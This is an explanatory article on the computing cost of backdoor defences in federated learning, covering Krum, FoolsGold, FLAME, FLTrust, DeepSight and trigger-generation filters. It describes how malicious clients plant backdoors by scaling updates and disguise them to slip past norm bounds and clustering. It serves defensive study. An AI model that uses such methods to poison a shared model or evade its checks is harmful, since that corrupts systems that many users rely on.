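# The computational cost of checking client updates for backdoors in federated learning

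## Federated learning, backdoors and the reasons for checking each update

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not hand over. Each party, or client, such as a phone, a hospital or a bank, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. A central server combines these changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since photos and typed messages are useful for training but few people want to upload them.

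The server has no access to the clients' data or training, so an attacker who controls a client can send back any update, including one that builds a backdoor into the shared model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs and act normally otherwise. Many defences inspect every client's update before the server adds it to the model. This inspection takes computing time, memory, network traffic and energy, and these demands grow with the number of clients, in some defences with the square of that number. Whether inspection is practical depends on the number of clients, the size of the model and how much of each update the server is allowed to access.

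### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. The server picks n clients and sends each of them the current model w, which is a list of d numbers, the model's parameters. Client i makes several training passes over its own examples, arrives at a changed model wᵢ, and returns the difference uᵢ = wᵢ − w. This difference is its update. The server then computes

w_new = w + (s₁/S)·u₁ + (s₂/S)·u₂ + … + (sₙ/S)·uₙ

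where sᵢ is the number of training examples on client i and S is the total over the n clients. McMahan and colleagues named the procedure federated averaging, or FedAvg. They wrote it as an average of the finished models, which comes to the same thing because the weights add up to one. A client with twice the data has twice the influence, and the server has to take the client's word for how much data it has. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, point out that a malicious client can simply lie about this.

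To combine n client updates, the server multiplies the d numbers in each update by a weight and adds them to a running total, which takes on the order of nd operations. A server that uses every update can hardly do less. *Flamingo* (2023), which presents a protocol for adding up private vectors, treats a sum of this kind as the minimum even for a system with no privacy protection. The server needs to store only d numbers, because it can add each update to the total as it arrives and then delete it. A check that compares two updates needs more memory, because the server must keep one until the other is available.

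McMahan and colleagues were much more concerned about communication than about the server's computation. They assumed that phones upload at one megabyte per second or less, take part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, and join a small number of rounds per day. They therefore had clients do several passes of training before reporting back, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with ordinary synchronised gradient descent. A defence that needs extra messages from clients adds to the communication that the method was meant to reduce.

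### From three hospitals to 6,500 phones

The number of clients in a round differs between deployments by a factor of a thousand or more. The largest recent figures come from Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese language model that Google trained on its older system with 6,500 phones per round, for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed. A round took place every 18 minutes on average, and each contributing phone took part a little over twice on average, so a server looking for phones that repeatedly sent malicious updates would have had almost no history to use. An English model, also with 6,500 phones per round, went through 8,616 rounds in 85 days, or one every 14 minutes.

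The same team has so far trained models of up to ten million parameters on Google's newer system. With n = 6,500 and d = 10 million, nd is 65 billion, and one round's updates take up 260 gigabytes at four bytes per number. One server can still average them fairly easily. A check that does several hundred times as much work per update would be much harder to finish in the quarter of an hour before the next round.

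Federations of institutions are far smaller. The Cancer AI Alliance links four American cancer centres and is running eight pilot projects, one of the four, Fred Hutch (2026), reported in March. Another four centres have funding from the US National Cancer Institute in 2026 to adapt MedGemma, a medical AI model, to match patients with clinical trials, according to NCI's *Federated Learning*. They will train LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, instead of retraining the whole model, so d stays low even though the underlying model is large. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* reports 50 rounds among three sites. A 2022 brain-tumour study by Pati and colleagues had 71 participants, which is towards the upper end for institutions. *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* presents it as one of the first large demonstrations.

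Banks are at an earlier stage. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026), a project of NVIDIA with J.P. Morgan, Bank of New York and Royal Bank of Canada, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues simulated five banks, each with 200,000 synthetic payment records. They used plain federated averaging, assumed every participant was honest, and did not test what a malicious participant could do.

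With three or four hospitals, the computation needed to check updates hardly matters unless the model is very large, but with phones it becomes a problem. A defence that compares every pair of updates makes six comparisons in a round with four hospitals and about 21 million in a training round for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard.

### How a client plants a backdoor

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish two ways to insert a backdoor, which an attacker can combine. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the client's training examples, for instance by adding pictures of green cars labelled "bird", then lets training run normally. In model modification, the attacker directly alters the model's parameters before the client sends them.

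Data poisoning alone is weak when there are many clients. The poisoned update enters the average with a weight of roughly 1/n, and the honest updates of later rounds wear away what is left of it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found a way round this that takes one multiplication. Suppose that all n clients have equal weight and that the attacker has trained a model x which contains the backdoor and otherwise works as well as w. The attacker's client sends n·(x − w) in place of x − w. The server then computes

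w_new = w + (1/n)·[n·(x − w) + the sum of the honest updates] = x + (1/n)·(the sum of the honest updates)

Late in training, the honest clients' updates nearly cancel out, so the new shared model is approximately x, and one client has replaced the model in a single round. An attacker who does not know n can raise the scaling factor a little each round and check how well the backdoor works.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The backdoors made the model label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or were in front of a striped wall. After a single malicious update, the attack success rate (the share of the attacker's inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output) rose to almost 100%, then declined gradually over the following rounds. Data poisoning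 alone failed in the same single-round setting. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the clients was as effective as data poisoning with 20%.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained a word predictor on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, each acting as a client, and tried to make it finish a chosen sentence with a chosen word. Eight malicious clients were enough for a mean attack success rate of 50%. Data poisoning would have needed far more, although the paper gives inconsistent figures: 400 clients in the introduction and 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, in the results.

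The backdoor did not show up in the model's ordinary accuracy because the attacker also trains on normal examples. Nguyen and colleagues write the attacker's goal as the sum of two losses, one over normal examples with their correct labels and one over the attacker's inputs with the attacker's labels, so minimising the sum means doing well on both. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each training batch of 64 images contained 20 backdoor images and 44 normal ones. The dataset has only 30 pictures of green cars, so a model that gets every one of them wrong loses almost nothing in overall accuracy. The server cannot measure the attack success rate directly because that requires the attacker's inputs, which it does not know.

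In a crude attack of this kind, the scaled update is far larger than the honest ones, so a server that sets a norm bound, an upper limit on the size of an update, will catch it or shrink it. But the attacker can plan for the limit. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes an attacker who keeps the update below M/β during training and then multiplies it by β, so that it stays within a bound of M. Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a term to the attacker's training loss that penalizes whatever the server's detector would flag as abnormal. The attacker can also embed the backdoor gradually through a series of poisoned updates over many rounds, which *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes as more realistic in practice than one-off replacement.

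Defence takes more computation because attackers can disguise their updates. The simplest test, which measures the length of an update, takes about d operations per client, but a careful attacker can pass it. Finer tests have to distinguish a disguised update from honest ones, which already differ a great deal because each client has different data, such as personal photos or messages. The server has to test each update before averaging, because averaging mixes it with n − 1 others and the server can no longer take it out.

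### Tools for hiding an update

Many systems, unlike those described so far, deliberately prevent the server from reading client updates, because a readable update can reveal a good deal about the client's data. Methods for hiding updates come up throughout the research on defences.

Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking parts that reveal it only when enough of them are combined. For example, two clients might hold the numbers 12 and 30, with all arithmetic wrapping around at 100. The first client picks 71 at random as one part, and the other part is 12 − 71 = −59, which wraps to 41. The second client splits 30 into 55 and 75 in the same way. One server receives 71 and 55, the other receives 41 and 75, and neither server can learn anything about the original numbers from its parts. The servers add their parts to get 26 and 16 after wrapping, and these add up to 42, the sum of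 12 and 30. In *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, Zhou (2026) applies this two-part scheme to every coordinate of each update. The scheme protects the clients only if the servers are non-colluding, meaning that they do not pool what they hold.

Secure aggregation is any protocol that reveals to the server only the sum of the updates. It can be built with two servers that hold shares, but the best-known version, SecAgg, published by Bonawitz and colleagues in 2017, needs only one. As *DisAgg* (2026) explains it, every two clients agree on a mask, a secret random vector as long as the update. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so each masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel out in the server's sum. If a phone drops out halfway, its masks remain in the sum, so the clients give each other secret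 shares in advance from which the server can recover them. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), SecAgg tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients and less than doubles the traffic. Even before any update is checked for backdoors, however, masks between all pairs make the server's communication and verification grow with n². A later version, SecAgg+, reduces this to the order of n log n by pairing each client with only a few others.

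Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on data without decrypting it. The server can add encrypted updates and get an encryption of their sum, which only the holder of the key can decrypt. *Flamingo* calls the approach elegant but says it requires more computation and communication than masking.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A client could use one to prove that its hidden update stays within a norm bound. This adds computation for the client, which produces the proof, and for the server, which verifies it.

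Trusted hardware is a processor area that keeps data hidden from the machine's owner and can prove which program it runs. In the newer Gboard system that Daly and colleagues describe, a phone first checks that the programs allowed to process its data appear in a public log, and then uploads its training examples in encrypted form. A key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. Training happens on Google's machines, so a malicious phone can still poison its data but has no update to scale up. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limitations.

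### A defence that needs to see what the system hides

Most defences against malicious clients begin by reading the individual updates. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) observes that robust aggregation rules, which try to limit the influence of unusual updates, typically assume access to "raw or lightly processed model updates". Secure aggregation removes that access by showing the server only the total. In the example above, the total of 42 could come from 12 and 30 or from 2 and 40.

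Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that secure aggregation helps the attacker. They wrote that the server can neither detect that a malicious model is in the sum nor tell who sent it. The first claim is slightly too strong for crude attacks, because a hugely scaled update makes the sum unusually large, and the server has access to the sum. The second claim holds in general, so even if the server flags a sum as suspicious, it cannot remove one client's contribution. *CQSA* (2026) and *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) still present secure aggregation as a limit on what a server can detect.

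The conflict between secure aggregation and checking each update is easy to overlook. Roth and colleagues suggest secure aggregation as follow-up work that would address their assumption of honest banks. It would protect the banks from a curious server, but it would increase the threat from a malicious bank, because the server would lose its only view of what that bank had sent.

The conflict between secure aggregation and checking each update is most severe when many clients take part in each round. Google's older Gboard system involved thousands of phones per round and used secure aggregation to limit what the server could observe. A filter that reads individual updates could not have worked with that system, however fast the server was.

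Most work on "verifiable" aggregation guards against a dishonest server rather than backdoored client updates. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) notes that standard secure aggregation does not stop the server from altering the final model. Zhou's protocol addresses this by having each client attach a short tag to its update. The tags add up in a way that lets clients confirm that the servers summed the updates correctly. This takes each client 18 milliseconds of computation for an update of 20,000 numbers. But Zhou assumes that the clients follow the protocol. If one of them submits a backdoored update, the servers will add it correctly and the verification will pass. The speed of this kind of verification is therefore no evidence that clients' updates can be checked for backdoors with little computation.

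### The problem as a 2022 survey stated it

In their 2022 survey, *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Zhilin Wang, Qiao Kang, Xinyi Zhang and Qin Hu wrote that a good defence should resist attacks, save resources and keep data private. They found that existing defences generally ignored the limits of the server's computing power. With few clients, they wrote, a server can verify the submitted models one by one, but with a huge number this "can consume a lot of time and energy" and delays the whole training process. Some defences require more computation because the server must first collect clean data and train its own model for comparison.

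The survey suggests spreading the checking across several servers, but notes that this brings communication overhead and privacy leakage. It does not work out the benefits or the drawbacks. It contains no measurements of time or energy and no estimate of how much traffic the extra servers would add, so it is better read as a statement of the problem than as evidence of its size.

Wang and colleagues dealt with model poisoning, by which they meant untargeted attacks that make the model worse in general, and they listed backdoor attacks separately. (Bagdasaryan and colleagues use "model poisoning" for their own backdoor attack.) The argument about computation also applies to backdoors, because reading n updates of d numbers takes the same work whatever the attacker wants. The findings about protection apply less well, because a server can notice a drop in overall accuracy, and a backdoor is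 designed to cause none. According to the survey, averaging offsets the effect of a single malicious client when there are many participants, but this holds only for an update of ordinary size, not for one that the attacker has multiplied by n.

Wang and colleagues gave two specific examples of aggregation rules that require a lot of computation, Krum and Bulyan. Both require the server to compute the distance between every pair of updates in a round, and Bulyan does so repeatedly.

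## Comparing every update with every other

Krum computes a table of n(n−1)/2 distances, one for each pair of updates. Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and the filtering stage of FLAME begin with a table of the same size, although FoolsGold and FLAME fill it with angles. To compute each entry, the server goes through the coordinates of both updates. The four defences then use the table in very different ways, but this step takes little computation.

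### Krum and Multi-Krum

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) sought a way to combine updates that works even when up to f of n clients send arbitrary vectors. They proved that no weighted average can do this, because one malicious client that knows the other updates can steer the result to any vector. Picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others tolerates one malicious client but not two. The first sends a distant vector, which pulls the average of all the updates towards it. The second sends that shifted average, which is picked because the average minimises the sum of squared distances. Searching for the tightest group of n − f updates would be safer, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially.

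Krum ignores distant updates when it scores each one. For update uᵢ the server does the following:

1. It computes the squared distance ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² to every other update, by adding up the squared differences over all d coordinates.
2. It sorts these distances and keeps the n − f − 2 smallest.
3. It adds them up to get the score of uᵢ.

The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The method requires n > 2f + 2, so with ten clients it can allow for three malicious ones. Each score is then the sum of five distances.

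Krum discards n − 1 updates, which wastes most of the clients' training, so Multi-Krum keeps several. Blanchard and colleagues proposed running Krum repeatedly, removing the winner each time, and wrote that this multiplies the computation by the number of updates kept. The computation doesn't have to grow that much, because removing one update doesn't change the distances between the others, so the server can reuse its table of distances. It can do the same for the repeated selection in Bulyan. Blanchard and colleagues also mentioned a simpler version that scores the updates only once. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) later used this version, in which the server drops the f updates with the worst scores and averages the rest.

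Krum's proof holds only under strict conditions. Honest updates must be random draws from a single distribution, and they must agree closely. For n = 100 and f = 20, the true update must be about 36 times as long as the typical distance between it and an honest client's update. Updates from clients with different photos or messages vary far too much to meet this condition. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a weaker guarantee for a slight variant of Krum, and this guarantee requires only f < n/2. With the same n and f, it limits the squared error to eight times the variance of the honest updates, so an attacker has more room when honest clients differ more.

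### FoolsGold

Fung and colleagues use the table to penalise updates that have close neighbours, which Krum rewards. Their method, FoolsGold, is meant to counter sybils, which are fake clients under one attacker's control. Sybils all push the model towards the same goal, so their updates should resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do.

The server adds up everything that client i has sent so far into a vector Hᵢ and computes, for every pair,

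cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ) = Hᵢ·Hⱼ / (‖Hᵢ‖ ‖Hⱼ‖)

It uses the angle because a sybil can change the length of its update freely but becomes less effective if it changes the direction. Let vᵢ be client i's highest cosine with any other client. If vⱼ is larger than vᵢ, the server multiplies their cosine by vᵢ/vⱼ, which protects an honest client whose update resembles a sybil's. Client i's weight is then one minus its highest remaining cosine. The server divides all the weights by the largest one and applies a logit function that pushes them towards 0 or 1. At the default setting, a weight below about 0.38 becomes zero, which rejects the update, and a weight above about 0.62 becomes one.

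In one test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, FoolsGold blocked an attack by 990 sybils on a system with ten honest clients. It does worst against a single attacker, because no other attacker is sending a similar update. Fung and colleagues suggest also running Multi-Krum to cover that case. Two sybils can also hide their similarity by adding a random vector to one update and subtracting it from the other, which leaves the sum unchanged. Fung and colleagues countered this by comparing only the coordinates that matter most to the model's output.

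For deep networks, they compared only the final layer. One of their models, VGGNet11, has 128 million parameters but only about 41,000 weights in its final layer, so each comparison takes roughly 3,000 times less work. Storing the history is a separate problem. Keeping 41,000 numbers for each of the 8.5 million phones that contributed to Google's Japanese keyboard model would take 1.4 terabytes.

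### FLAME's filter

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) combines a filter with two steps that need less computation. For the filter, the server first computes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between every two clients' whole models wᵢ, which takes the same amount of computation as comparing their updates uᵢ. It then groups the clients by these distances using HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups of points without needing the number of groups in advance.

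HDBSCAN links all n clients into a tree with the smallest possible total distance along its links. It then merges clients into groups, starting with the shortest link. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues set the minimum group size to n/2 + 1, so at most one group can qualify, and they assume that this majority is honest. The server rejects every client outside this group. Earlier defences that always split the updates into two clusters would reject honest clients when nobody was attacking, and an attacker with several different backdoors could get one of them into the honest cluster.

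After filtering, the server takes the median length of all n updates, including the rejected ones, and shrinks any update longer than the median to that length. It averages the accepted updates and adds a little random noise to the result. These last steps take on the order of nd operations.

Clustering adds little computation once the table of distances is complete. Building the tree from the table takes on the order of n² operations, whatever the size of the model. With 10,000 clients, that is about 10⁸ operations, compared with 10¹⁵ to fill in the table for an 11-million-parameter model. Sorting the distances in Krum also adds little. Blanchard and colleagues give the total running time as O(n²(d + log n)), and log n is tiny next to d. Clustering requires substantial computation only when the updates are hidden from the server.

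### The bill for 11 million parameters

ResNet-18, an image classifier that Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues used in some of their tests, has about 11 million parameters. Comparing two updates of that size takes one multiplication and one addition per coordinate, or 2d operations. This holds for Euclidean distance as well, because

‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² = ‖uᵢ‖² + ‖uⱼ‖² − 2uᵢ·uⱼ

and the server needs each length only once. The whole table therefore takes n(n−1)/2 × 2d = n(n−1)d operations. That is about 10¹¹ for 100 clients, 10¹³ for 1,000 and 10¹⁵ for 10,000. At four bytes per number, each update takes up 44 megabytes, so the server has to store 4.4, 44 or 440 gigabytes.

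Whether the quadratic term matters depends on the hardware. If the server sustains 10¹³ operations per second, which a single data-centre graphics processor can do, and receives updates at ten gigabits per second, then updates from 100 clients take 3.5 seconds to arrive and 0.01 seconds to compare. With 10,000 clients, they take about six minutes to arrive and two minutes to compare. Comparing takes longer than receiving only above around 32,000 clients, whatever the model's size, because both times are proportional to d. At 10¹¹ operations per second, that threshold falls to 320 clients. Comparing 10,000 updates would then take three hours, whereas Google's keyboard models went through a round every 14 to 18 minutes.

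Memory can run out sooner, since a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes holds only about 1,800 of these updates. The server can work in slices instead, because a dot product is a sum over coordinates. It loads the first million coordinates of all 10,000 updates, which take 40 gigabytes, adds their contribution to the table and moves on to the next million. It reads every number just once, and the table takes only about 200 megabytes. But unlike in plain averaging, the server still has to keep all 440 gigabytes somewhere until the last client has reported. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) lists both the pairwise cosines and the memory for storing models as limits on how far FoolsGold can scale.

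### Rules that need no pairs

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studies two rules that treat each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise median is the middle of the n values that the clients sent for one parameter. The trimmed mean removes a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Sorting n values takes about n log₂ n steps, so sorting the values for all d parameters takes about nd log₂ n. The server still has to hold all the updates, because it cannot find a median until it has every value.

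Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) consider Krum's pairwise distances to require too much computation when there are many clients. In *FLTrust*, they compare each update with a single reference instead. The server has a small clean dataset, about 100 examples, and trains on it in every round as a client would to produce an update u₀. Each client's trust score is the cosine between its update uᵢ and u₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every uᵢ to the length of u₀ and takes an average weighted by trust. Besides its own training, the server computes one dot product, one length and one weighted addition for each client, which takes about 6d operations per client. If u₀ is ready before the clients report, the server can process each update as it arrives and then delete it.

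For a model of 11 million parameters, the counts are:

| Rule | Operations | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Must hold all updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2nd | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹¹ | No |
| FLTrust, without the server's training | 6nd | 7 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹¹ | No |
| Median or trimmed mean | nd log₂ n | 7 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10¹² | Yes |
| All pairs | n(n−1)d | 10¹¹ | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | Yes |

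FLTrust takes little computation because it relies on a clean dataset that resembles the clients' data, which the other rules don't need. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google collecting this data by having its employees type on its keyboard. They report that fewer than 100 examples were enough to keep the model accurate when 40% to 60% of clients were malicious and knew about the defence, though those attackers were trying to make the model inaccurate, not to plant a backdoor. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, argue that FLTrust cannot stop backdoors built on rare inputs, since the server's dataset probably doesn't contain them.

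### What the comparisons bought in FLAME's tests

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues tested several defences against constrain-and-scale, the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which the malicious client trains its update to look normal. They used a word predictor trained on Reddit posts, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and a detector of malware in the network traffic of household devices. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the model's ordinary accuracy, both in per cent:

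| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 22.6 | 81.9 / 89.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Krum | 100 / 9.6 | 100 / 56.7 | 100 / 84.0 |
| FoolsGold | 0 / 22.5 | 100 / 52.3 | 100 / 99.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 / 22.0 | 0 / 50.1 | 0 / 87.7 |
| Clipping and noise, no filter | 14.0 / 18.9 | 0 / 78.9 | 14.8 / 82.3 |
| FLAME | 0 / 22.3 | 0 / 91.9 | 0 / 99.8 |

FLAME reduced the attack success rate to 0% on all three datasets with almost no loss of accuracy. The median also reached 0% on all three, with far less computation, but it nearly halved accuracy on CIFAR-10. In these tests, FLAME's extra computation preserved accuracy but did not lower the attack success rate any further than the median did.

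Krum did worse than no defence at all on CIFAR-10. According to the detection figures, the one update it selected was malicious on all three datasets. Fung and colleagues had seen a similar problem with Multi-Krum. When honest clients have very different data and the malicious ones resemble each other, the malicious updates have the closest neighbours and get the best scores.

Huang and colleagues partly blame Euclidean distance. With millions of coordinates, they argue, the nearest and farthest updates end up almost equally far away. They prefer Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences, because the gap between nearest and farthest is larger by a factor of about √d. But Manhattan distances are themselves larger by about the same factor, which weakens their argument. Under their defence, the server reduces each update to three numbers (two lengths and an angle) and compares clients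 only on those, so the computation needed for the pairwise comparisons no longer depends on the size of the model. With this defence, they report a 3.06% success rate for an attack that targets rare inputs and also keeps its updates short.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues report a "true positive rate" for FLAME, but they define it as the share of rejected updates that were malicious, which is normally called precision. A true positive rate is normally the share of malicious updates that were rejected. Similarly, their "true negative rate" is the share of accepted updates that were honest. On Reddit the two figures are 22.2% and 100%, so the filter rejected every malicious update, but also about three and a half honest updates for each malicious one. An ordinary true positive rate of 22.2% would mean that it missed most of the malicious updates. On CIFAR-10 the figures are 23.8% and 86.2%, so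 about one accepted update in seven was malicious, and clipping and noise had to deal with those.

The filter failed completely when the attackers did more to blend in. In a test with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, each attacker mixed a different random share of poisoned data, between 5% and 20%, into its training set. This closed the gap between the malicious and honest models, and with filtering alone the attack success rate was 100%. The reported rates imply that the server accepted all 80 malicious updates and only about 40 of the 120 honest ones, so filtering raised the attackers' share from 40% to about two thirds. When the server also clipped the updates and added noise, the attack success rate fell to 0%, although the filter still missed nearly all the attackers.

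In that test, the step that required the most computation did harm, and the steps that required little protected the model. Another of their experiments, on network traffic with 40 malicious clients out of 100, supports the filter. Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level that cut ordinary accuracy to 54.2%. With the filter, a tenth of that noise was enough and accuracy was 80.5%. Adding clipping raised accuracy to 100%. But the experiment has no run with only clipping and noise. The closest result is the clipping-and-noise row in the table above, which comes from a more generic method, so it remains unclear how much the pairwise comparisons add to FLAME's own clipping and noise.

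The paper also includes a proof that the noise removes backdoors. The proof is based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one piece of data can affect a result. The limit is a factor of e^ε, so it is meaningful only when ε is small. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues set ε to 3,705 for image classification, which makes the theorem's guarantee practically empty, so the case for FLAME depends on its experiments.

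### Attackers who stay inside the crowd

These results date from 2021, and researchers have since questioned how far such tests can be trusted. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who built a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences in *SoK*, criticise researchers for usually testing a defence in isolation against a handful of attacks. Several of the attacks they describe exploit the spread of the honest updates. In "A Little Is Enough", the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate and moves every coordinate by a small multiple of that deviation, which gets the update past Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean. In the Min-Max attack, the attacker pushes an update as far as possible while keeping it no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Both attacks are meant to ruin the model, but someone planting a backdoor can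 also hide an update within this spread, and a finer comparison of distances will not expose it if its distances are all normal.

Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) make this case against FLAME and FLTrust in *Defending the Edge*. Clustering works only if malicious updates lie apart from honest ones, and the paper gives examples where the two overlap. A defence that relies on one measure, such as FLTrust's cosine, gives the attacker a single number to optimise. A backdoor has to keep working across rounds, and they found that this makes a malicious client's model vary less in its responses to different inputs than an honest client's model. In their defence, the server therefore runs 64 of its own examples through every submitted model and measures how much the internal responses vary. They report an average attack success rate of about 1.67% when clients have different kinds of data.

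This does not reduce the computation needed for checking. One of the six measures is each client's highest cosine similarity with any other client, as in FoolsGold, computed over all the model's parameters. The server still has to compare every pair of clients, and it must also run every client's model.

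## Testing each submitted model on data

Lengths and angles show how far an update moves the model, but not what the moved model does. To find out, the server can add each update to the shared model and run the result on test inputs, as Obioma and colleagues do with 64 examples. One run of a model on one input is a forward pass. If a forward pass takes P operations, testing n models on b inputs takes

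n × b × P

operations, which grows in proportion to n rather than n².

But P is often far larger than d. In a fully connected layer, P is about 2d, because each parameter is used once per input, for one multiplication and one addition. A convolutional layer reuses the parameters of a small filter at every position in the image. For 32 by 32 pixel images, the usual version of ResNet-18 takes about 1.1 billion operations per image, or 100 per parameter.

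With 1,000 test images, testing takes about 10¹⁴ operations for 100 clients and 10¹⁶ for 10,000. A server that sustains 10¹³ operations per second needs 11 seconds for 100 clients and 18 minutes for 10,000. Comparing every pair of updates takes the same server 0.01 seconds and two minutes, respectively. Pairwise comparison takes more computation than testing only when the number of clients, n, exceeds bP/d, which is 100,000 here and 2,000 for a fully connected model. For image models, testing therefore usually takes more computation than the quadratic methods it is supposed to improve on.

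Testing doesn't necessarily save memory either. The server can run each model as it arrives and keep only a short record of the outputs, but if it compares those records to decide which updates to accept, it still has to store every update until the last client has reported.

### Noise or real examples

Random noise is the easiest test input because the server needs no data to make it. *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses this method. Noise has no correct label, so the server measures how a client's training has shifted the outputs. For each class, it divides the probability from the client's model by the probability from the old shared model, then averages this ratio over all the inputs. Clients with similar training data should shift the outputs in similar ways.

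The server also measures the direction in which each client changed the last layer and how strongly the client changed that layer's parameters for each class. It clusters the clients separately on each of the three measurements. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) describes how the server then builds a new distance table from the three results and clusters the clients a final time. The server treats a client as suspicious if its update concentrates on a few classes, because an attacker typically trains on many examples with the same target label. It removes a whole cluster when suspicious clients make up more than a set share of it.

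*Venomancer* (2024), which tests its own attack against DeepSight, sets that share at one third and uses three batches of 20,000 random inputs, or 60,000 forward passes per client. With ResNet-18 and the server above, these passes would take 11 minutes for 100 clients and 18 hours for 10,000.

Real examples are more informative, so the server can use fewer of them. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, use 100 clean test examples per class, which the server must hold. The procedure has four steps:

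1. The server runs all b examples through each client's model and records the output vectors.
2. For each model, it computes the cosine distance between every two output vectors. The resulting table shows which examples the model treats alike.
3. It compares the tables of every two clients using one minus their correlation.
4. It gives each client an outlier score, which is high when the client lies in a sparser neighbourhood than its nearest neighbours do. It removes the clients above a threshold and repeats the scoring until none remain above it.

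The repetition matters when several clients are malicious. They can be each other's neighbours and make each other look normal, so removing the most obvious ones exposes the rest.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues give the worst-case cost, in this notation, as n·b² + f·n², where the first term is for filling in the tables and the second is for at most f rounds of outlier scoring. They count a forward pass as a single step, which leaves out the factor P. They also count the comparison of two clients as one step, but each table has b(b−1)/2 distinct entries, so comparing all pairs takes on the order of n²b² operations. With ten classes, each table has about 500,000 entries, while ResNet-18 has 22 times as many parameters. Even for 10,000 clients, these comparisons take only about 5 × 10¹³ operations, so the forward passes still account for most of the computation.

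Checking ten clients took from 2.1 seconds for a small image classifier to 9.1 seconds for a text classifier trained on Yahoo Answers. With 20 clients, the text classifier took 24 seconds on average. Doubling the number of clients raised the time 2.7-fold, although Zhang, Xue and colleagues call the growth linear. Two client counts are too few to show how the time would grow with more clients.

In the main tests by Zhang, Xue and colleagues, the attack success rate stayed at or below 4.9% on all five datasets, even when four of the ten clients were malicious. The server also detected every attack by a client that kept its update close to earlier honest ones. But that client was disguising its parameters, and the server was comparing outputs. A better-informed attacker would train its model to produce the same table as an honest model. The researchers argue that this would make the backdoor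 too weak to matter, but they report no experiment with such an attacker.

### Generating the test inputs

A server without clean data can try to generate inputs that expose a backdoor. *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents such a defence, now known as FilterFL. It searches what the model has just learned for the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor.

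The server first averages all the updates, including any malicious ones, into a provisional model. It then trains a generator, a network that turns random noise into one image for each class c, to minimise

γ × (spread of the old model's class probabilities) + (1 − γ) × (1 − the provisional model's probability for c)

where γ balances the two parts. A good image therefore leaves the old model undecided and makes the provisional model confident. Models learn a trigger faster than they learn ordinary features, so the image for the attacker's target class tends to contain the trigger. In a second stage, the server looks for patterns that pull other images into the class when laid over them, which ordinary features rarely do. Finally, it runs every client's model on the resulting trigger images, removes the models that clearly recognise them, and averages the others.

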